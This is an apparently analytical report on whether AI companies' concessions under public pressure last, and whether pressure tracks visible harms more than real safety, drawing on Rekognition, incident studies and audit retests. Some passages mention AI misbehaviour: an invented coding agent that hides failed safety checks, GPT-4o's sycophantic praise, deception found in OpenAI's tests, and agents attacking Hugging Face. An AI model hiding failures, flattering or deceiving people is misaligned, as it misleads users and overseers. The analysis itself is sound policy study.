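Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, has lasted longer than the one year it first announced. When Amazon announced the moratorium on 10 June 2020, it said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Pressure had been building for about two years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mugshots. Amazon disputed the findings, but civil rights groups and some of its own investors urged it to stop selling the technology to police (Fortune, 2020).

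The national protests over the police killing of George Floyd were probably the immediate trigger for Amazon's decision. IBM had also announced two days earlier that it would stop selling facial recognition. Amazon's sudden decision after a long wait suggests that years of criticism had little effect until the political climate changed.

On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, as the ACLU (2021) reported. The company did not say why, according to Pisani. The moratorium was still in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published in May 2026. It covers only one feature, face comparison, and only when police departments use it in criminal investigations. Police may still use face comparison to look for missing people. Another clause requires law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose how they use facial recognition,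 so the terms allow some investigative uses.

Critics have questioned whether Amazon keeps even this narrow promise. After the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that the service had many features unrelated to faces. A former employee alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's facial recognition to UK police. Amazon denied the allegation, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

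The police moratorium does not cover military customers. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* describes leaked documents about an Israeli military department that used Rekognition in early 2024. The documents do not show that Rekognition led to any particular arrest. Amazon replied that it could not see what customers did with its services. If that is true, Amazon also has to rely largely on police departments to obey the moratorium.

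Amazon's one-year pause has lasted more than six years, and Congress still has not passed the rules the company said it was waiting for. In September 2026, lawmakers revived a bill that would require explicit congressional approval for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

### What a study of 43 disputes found

Two company histories are not enough to explain why some changes last. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, looked for patterns in a larger group of disputes. They searched a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news coverage, and found 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people or groups made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and excluded manifestos and general online criticism. They stopped adding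 cases when further ones revealed nothing new, which left 43.

One researcher coded every case and wrote a timeline for it. Two others each checked half of the cases. They disagreed with the first researcher in 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence, and settled the disagreements by finding more sources.

The study sorts the responses of companies and authorities into six strategies:

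1. Denying responsibility, as when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity".
2. Denying or playing down the harm.
3. Restricting who can complain, or where.
4. Defending the system as the right choice.
5. Keeping information secret.
6. Making a strategic concession, or delaying.

The sixth category matters most to whether changes last. It includes helping individual complainants without changing the system, making minor repairs, and continuing a disputed practice during an appeal. For example, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, but in 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt because it still had not fully replaced it.

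Pi and colleagues classify outcomes by what changed. Individuals may get compensation, an organisation may repair or abandon a system, or a wider policy may change. The remaining disputes end with a symbolic response or no resolution. The researchers identify five factors that shaped the result:

- how visible the harm was and how clearly it could be traced to someone
- whether the challengers formed coalitions and attracted attention
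- what compliance would cost, and whether the organisation had an alternative
- whether anyone could enforce a decision
- how the challengers framed the problem

Four disputes ended within a year because the harm was obvious and there was an easy alternative. In one, the British government dropped an algorithm for school grades and used teachers' assessments instead. Protests by Google staff did not end Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government whose terms prevent Google from withdrawing its services. A company that signs such a contract may be unable to make concessions that people later ask for.

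The study is a limited guide to AI releases because it covers welfare formulas, hiring software, facial recognition and data centres, and its challengers include unions, regulators and people who went to court. Only two of its cases, Maven and Character.AI, appear in the persistence table. The study uses cases chosen for variety and relies on public sources, so the share that succeeded is not a reliable estimate of how often challenges succeed in general.

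It also measures how long each dispute lasted, not how long the result held. It records Maven as resolved in the same year, with Google abandoning the project and making a wider policy change, but Google later dropped the policy. It also lists the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda as abandoned. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021 after it produced hate speech, but released a new version the next year. The researchers warn that victories are often partial and reversible.

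### Why some changes last

It is plausible that a change lasts when the company gives up little by keeping it. The sacrifice has to stay small, though, because the threat that prompted the change may fade. Character.AI's ban affected a small part of its declared users, and Anthropic gave up little by adding notices about Fable's limits. Amazon probably lost little business too, since most police departments already bought facial recognition from lesser-known firms. Google's pledge required little sacrifice in 2018 but much more once the Pentagon wanted frontier models. But a change that requires little sacrifice can also be easy to undo. Google gave up little by removing Gemma from AI Studio, and it still brought the model back.

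Reporters and campaigners have repeatedly asked whether Amazon was breaking its moratorium, and this scrutiny probably helped keep it in place. Google dropped its pledge even though its employees were watching closely. Scrutiny seems to work only if the people watching can still penalize the company, and Google's staff had lost much of their power to do so.

The effect of litigation depends on what the plaintiffs want. Character.AI kept its ban after agreeing to settle several families' suits in January 2026, so it did not treat the ban as a temporary defence. OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o as a concession to its users, but lawsuits probably contributed to the model's second removal. Amazon kept its moratorium even though no known lawsuit forced it to.

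Writing a change into law is the most obvious way to make it last, because laws make changes harder to reverse, but the table offers almost no evidence about this. The EU's ban on nudification tools is only days old. No law requires Character.AI's ban, so the company could still lift it. The longer record in Pi and colleagues is mixed. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but in 2024 voters weakened the city's oversight by letting police adopt new surveillance tools and seek approval up to a year later. Laws also have to be enforced. European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but it has avoided paying most of that.

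The absence of a rival is the weakest of these explanations. A company should find it easier to withhold a feature that no competitor sells, and Google's history fits this, since its rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms before it did. But Amazon kept its moratorium while other firms continued to supply the police, and Character.AI has kept its ban although teenagers can use other chatbots.

Fifteen cases are too few to establish a general rule about which changes last, though they can rule out simple ones. Gemma's return shows that changes that cost a company little do not always last, and Amazon's moratorium shows that a withdrawal can last even when rivals sell the same thing. The sample cannot show which cause matters most, because the causes overlap. Character.AI's ban cost the company fairly little, was closely watched and was linked to lawsuits, and any of these might explain why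 it survived. Companies may also have quietly reversed changes that the table counts as kept.

The seven pauses and delays that were not aimed at a particular kind of user all ended within a year. Character.AI withdrew a feature from minors and Amazon withdrew one from police departments, and both companies kept selling to everyone else. Meta's pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters will be a useful test of whether restrictions on one group last longer, because the company has promised teenagers a new version. If the new version can discuss anything, as the old characters could, such restrictions may be less durable than the Character.AI and Amazon cases suggest.

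## Does pressure favour real safety or only visible harms?

A change made under political pressure can last for years and still do little for safety. Officials and the public sometimes concentrate on harms that outsiders can easily see, reproduce and attribute to a named product, while worse dangers get little attention. Companies sometimes respond by stopping the reported example without fixing the underlying fault. But visible failures have sometimes led to deeper repairs, and the US government's cybersecurity interventions of 2026 concerned a danger that had mostly not yet materialised.

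### What oil companies did in 1979

Evidence that companies respond to political pressure mostly where the public is paying attention goes back to the 1979 oil crisis, when rising fuel prices made American oil companies a political target. In *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, Erfle and McMillan (1990) measured political pressure by the amount of television coverage of the crisis and compared it with the prices companies charged for two unregulated fuels. Households buy home heating oil, so voters notice its price, while residual fuel oil, a heavier product, goes mostly to power stations, factories and ships.

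Television coverage affected what major domestic oil companies charged for heating oil, relative to less visible sellers, but not what they charged for residual fuel oil. The same companies sold both fuels, so a general change in their costs or management probably doesn't explain the difference. They seem to have held down the price of heating oil because its buyers were also angry voters.

A companion study by Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1989), *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis*, compared domestic and foreign companies. Coverage influenced the domestic companies' heating oil prices but not the foreign companies', and it had no effect on either group's residual fuel oil prices. The study's explanation is that domestic companies restrained their prices to make hostile government action less likely.

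Visibility did not always have the same effect. *Regulation via Threats* (1990), by the same three researchers, found that large, well-known companies limited their diesel price increases when the industry was getting a lot of coverage. They held back less when the government was busy with other issues, or when they could blame instability in the Middle East.

An AI developer is in a similar position if it sells a chatbot that millions of people use and also trains models that hardly anyone outside the company sees. The oil studies suggest it will respond first to pressure over the chatbot, but they are less helpful for predicting whether its response will work. An oil company can lower a price in a day, and its customers benefit at once, but a developer may announce a safeguard that fails.

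### Which AI harms people hear about

News coverage of AI goes beyond chatbot scandals. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to categorise the negative effects described in 16,312 of them, and an article could fall into more than one category.

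| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Journalists do cover harms that are spread thinly over many people, since the most common category includes them. But an article about one chatbot's answer gives a senator a named product to complain about, which an article about the future of work rarely does. The study also leaves out six of the 12 categories the researchers drew up, because the language model did not classify them well enough. One of the six was system and operational risks, so the figures don't measure how much attention malfunctions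 receive.

An outlet's politics also affects which AI risks it covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country comparison by the same researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones most often covered socioeconomic and environmental risks. A politician's view of the most urgent AI danger may therefore depend partly on which outlets they read.

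Databases of AI incidents are biased toward sudden events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that these databases rely on news reports and so contain too many acute, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse ones. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that two of the main databases also define an incident as a single event, which excludes most harms that build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, lists emotional dependence and subtle persuasion among the harms that are probably undercounted. A teenager's death is easier to record than a million teenagers each seeing their friends a little less often, because only the death has a date and can produce a lawsuit and a chat log.

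People may still demand action when they can't identify a responsible company. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents, 48 of which had a recorded public response. Neither the developer nor the user of the AI system was known in 9.4% of all incidents, compared with 29% of those with a response. Most of the incidents with no known developer or user involved deepfakes. In one case, fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school led parents, the school, the police and legislators to act. Without a named product, the pressure falls on schools and lawmakers instead of on a company's release decisions.

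#### What companies notice

Companies' reports to investors show a similar imbalance. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator before and after each incident. These filings must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democracy or the distribution of power. For half of the incidents, the company never disclosed the relevant type of risk.

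Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed in its filings both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet disclosed no matching risk. These results depend partly on the number of risk categories. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the undisclosed share falls from 50% to 42%. Filings also show what a company thinks investors should know, which may differ from what its engineers are fixing.

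Company staff use public failures to win support for safety work. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in 2023. All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing".

Staff had more success with some subjects than others. One participant got "great traction" on privacy and fairness, which colleagues already knew about, but found it harder to interest them in accountability, transparency or the effects of AI on workers. Another worked for a company that was so afraid of criticism that it would not discuss its responsible AI work or introduce anything that made it visible. The interviews show how public failures can help staff but not how often they do, because the sample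 is small and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts.

### When visibility and damage give opposite priorities

Suppose a company has found three faults in its AI products, and each would cost $500,000 to repair. It expects to lose $20,000 in business for every critical news story. These figures are invented.

| Fault | News stories per year | Cost to the company | Expected damage to other people |
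|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults public figures | 200 | $4 million | $50,000 |
| A chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine | 20 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| A coding agent hides failed safety checks | 1 | $20,000 | $10 million |

A company that considers only publicity will stop the insults but won't repair the coding agent or the medical answers, since repairing either would cost more than the bad press. A company that wants to prevent damage will repair those two and leave the insults, because stopping them would cost $500,000 and prevent only $50,000 of damage.

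The figure for the coding agent assumes a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. If the true chance were below 0.05%, the repair would cost more than the expected damage it prevented. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability before an accident, but insults are easy to count. A preference for visible harms may therefore reflect the stronger evidence for them as well as the greater publicity they receive.

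Formal action can bring the two rankings closer together. If patients could sue and recover the full $1 million, the company would have a financial reason to correct the medical answers even if no reporter noticed them. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly argue that public authorities could turn harms to outsiders into financial risks for companies. Liability would work less well for the coding agent, because a company might not be able to pay for a $1 billion accident.

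### How to recognise a real fix

Most recorded incidents lead to no known repair. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined 1,060 incidents and found that 10.6% led to technical changes meant to prevent a recurrence. In another 4.4%, the system was shut down or discontinued.

Companies also publish little about what they have learned. Richards and colleagues found only a few official responses that companies issued on their own initiative, and none explained what the company would do differently. They count Google's first statement about Gemini's historical images among these, which is a little harsh because Google explained the cause two days later.

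Outsiders therefore need their own ways to tell a real fix from a surface fix. Four tests are useful:

1. *It covers variants.* The product should also handle cases that differ from the reported one in wording, language or target. A filter that blocks a character's name but not a misspelling of it fails.
2. *It holds in later models.* A company can keep its policy, and so count as having kept its change in the persistence table, while a new model brings the fault back.
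3. *It survives independent retesting.* People who do not work for the company should repeat the test some weeks later, using examples that the company has not seen.
4. *It does not move the harm elsewhere.* Testers should check the company's other products, the services that users may switch to, and the harmless requests that the product now refuses.

A small test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If testers try 50 randomly chosen variants and none gets through, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.) A product that receives 100,000 such requests a month could fail almost 6,000 times a month.

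### The facial analysis audits

The evidence from one early case, in facial analysis, is unusually good because researchers tested the products again. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades examined programs that classified faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates above 30% for darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

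*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in this table is the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each program classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Overall error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
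| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced theirs, so it is a stated cause of their improvements. The companies had not received the test photos, so they could not simply have trained their programs on them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is less conclusive because nobody had tested those two in 2017. They may also have improved, from an even worse starting point.

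#### What happened after the second audit

The improvement lasted and extended to new faces. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photos of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been through a public audit and released a new version. The gap in classifying gender was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no one had audited before.

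When the programs estimated age, however, the gap between groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that an audit may lead companies to fix only the task it covers.

That explanation is plausible, but age is also harder to judge. Even with an eight-year margin of error, Microsoft was right 74% of the time and Amazon only 58%. Clarifai had a smaller age gap, about 11 points, although nobody had audited it on age either. Without an earlier age test, nobody can say whether Microsoft and Amazon had improved on it.

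In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms and found a related problem in programs that check whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can let a stranger into someone's account, so it may do more damage than a wrong guess about gender.

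One attempted remedy also caused a different harm. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more varied set of faces from Flickr photos of people who had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. It left the facial recognition market in June 2020. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a later paper, tests newer products, image generators from Google and OpenAI, for gender and skin-tone bias. Earlier repairs to facial analysis programs could not have prevented bias in these generators.

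### How recent changes do on the four tests

No recent case has comparable evidence on all four points, but the known facts are enough for a rough assessment.

| Change | Covers variants? | Holds in later models? | Survives retesting? | Moves the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes Gemma from AI Studio | No, the same model stayed available elsewhere | Not known | No known test | Possibly, to other ways of using Gemma |
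| OpenAI filters copyrighted characters in Sora | No, misspelled names got through | OpenAI closed the product | No | Not known |
| X limits Grok's edits of real people's photos | No | Not known | No, Grok still complied with most test prompts | Possibly, from public posts to private chats |
| OpenAI protects teenagers on ChatGPT | Partly | Not known | Refusals of explicit roleplay did, but several other protections did not | Possibly, to rival chatbots |

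DeepSeek's decision to stop sending Korean users' prompts to ByteDance's affiliate probably does better. It ended the practice itself, so users had no filter to get around, though the company could resume it without users noticing. Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 is harder to judge, because weaker models could already do what the blocked jailbreak had unlocked.

#### Safer conversations, more of them

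A fix can also make each conversation safer while total harm grows. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support on these subjects. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share, and OpenAI's figures for undesirable answers, to all the main chatbots.

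| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesirable answers | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with undesirable answers | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the chatbots became much safer per conversation, but the number of bad answers still rose by about two-thirds because so many more people were using the chatbots. The totals are very uncertain because OpenAI measured its error rates on especially difficult conversations, and other companies' chatbots may be better or worse. The researchers' model gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

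The researchers estimate that the share of undesirable answers was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Most of the improvement therefore came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, before the Raine family sued and the FTC sent its orders. Pressure that autumn can explain at most the drop from 20% to 8%, though earlier criticism may have influenced GPT-5.

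### What attention to visible harms can achieve

Visible harms have already hurt people, including the women whose photos Grok altered to undress them and the families who sued Character.AI. Officials who put off these cases to study more speculative dangers would be abandoning people they could help now. Some visible faults are also severe, although the invented example assumed that such faults do little damage.

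A visible failure can also reveal a less visible one. After users complained about GPT-4o's absurd praise, OpenAI traced the flattery to its training rewards and found that it had no specific test for sycophancy. It promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block future launches. If OpenAI keeps that promise, the benefit will go well beyond fixing the replies that users joked about. The attack on Hugging Face likewise drew attention to how developers contain their agents during testing, which few outsiders could have examined before.

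Pressure is more likely to improve real safety when someone has to explain what caused a failure. OpenAI published an account of the training error, whereas a company that only switches off a feature may never look for the cause. Wang and colleagues found that employees elsewhere can also use the failure to win support for preventive work. But if a company keeps quiet for fear of criticism, outsiders cannot test its safeguards.

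The 2026 cybersecurity interventions are the clearest exception to the idea that pressure follows visible harms. The White House asked for limits on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 mainly because of attacks that might happen later. The July attack on Hugging Face then showed that AI agents could damage another company's systems.

Unlike the changes to Grok or Gemini, these interventions did not depend on public outcry. The harm was still in the future, but officials could see demonstrations of the models' hacking abilities, and they had a direct interest because the government's own networks were at risk. They paid less attention to dangers that were harder to demonstrate. The June executive order set a threshold for hacking but none for help with biological weapons.

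### Deceptive behaviour and other hidden risks

Deception by a model is especially hard to address through public pressure. A user who is falsely told that a task is finished may never find out, and may be unable to reproduce the behaviour for a journalist. Outsiders mostly learn about it from developers' own tests or from specialists to whom developers give access. The public does hear about the general subject, since the existential risks in the 27-country news study include AI that acts against human interests. But a legislator who reads an article about that possibility does not learn which product to complain about.

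OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because its own tests found more deception. A developer can therefore act on a hidden risk without a public outcry if it looks for the risk and is willing to give up a launch.

Outside pressure aimed at less visible risks has mostly produced information and promises, such as the names of Google's outside testers and OpenAI's restated pledge of computing power for safety research. One of the testers, Apollo Research, specialises in testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, but it had already done its tests. Neither response is evidence that either company did more research on deception.

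Formal rules cover more of this area than most letters and headlines do. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027, require frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. Neither law requires these reports to be made public, so they may help officials but not outside researchers. Much deception would also fall below the reporting threshold, because a model can mislead its user without causing a catastrophe or escaping control.

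No published study seems to have examined whether outside pressure has increased work on deceptive behaviour in AI models. A good study would need monthly figures for the staff and computing power each developer devoted to the subject, so that researchers could compare changes with the dates of letters, hearings and news stories. Developers do not publish those figures. A legislator who wanted to influence this work could start by asking for them.
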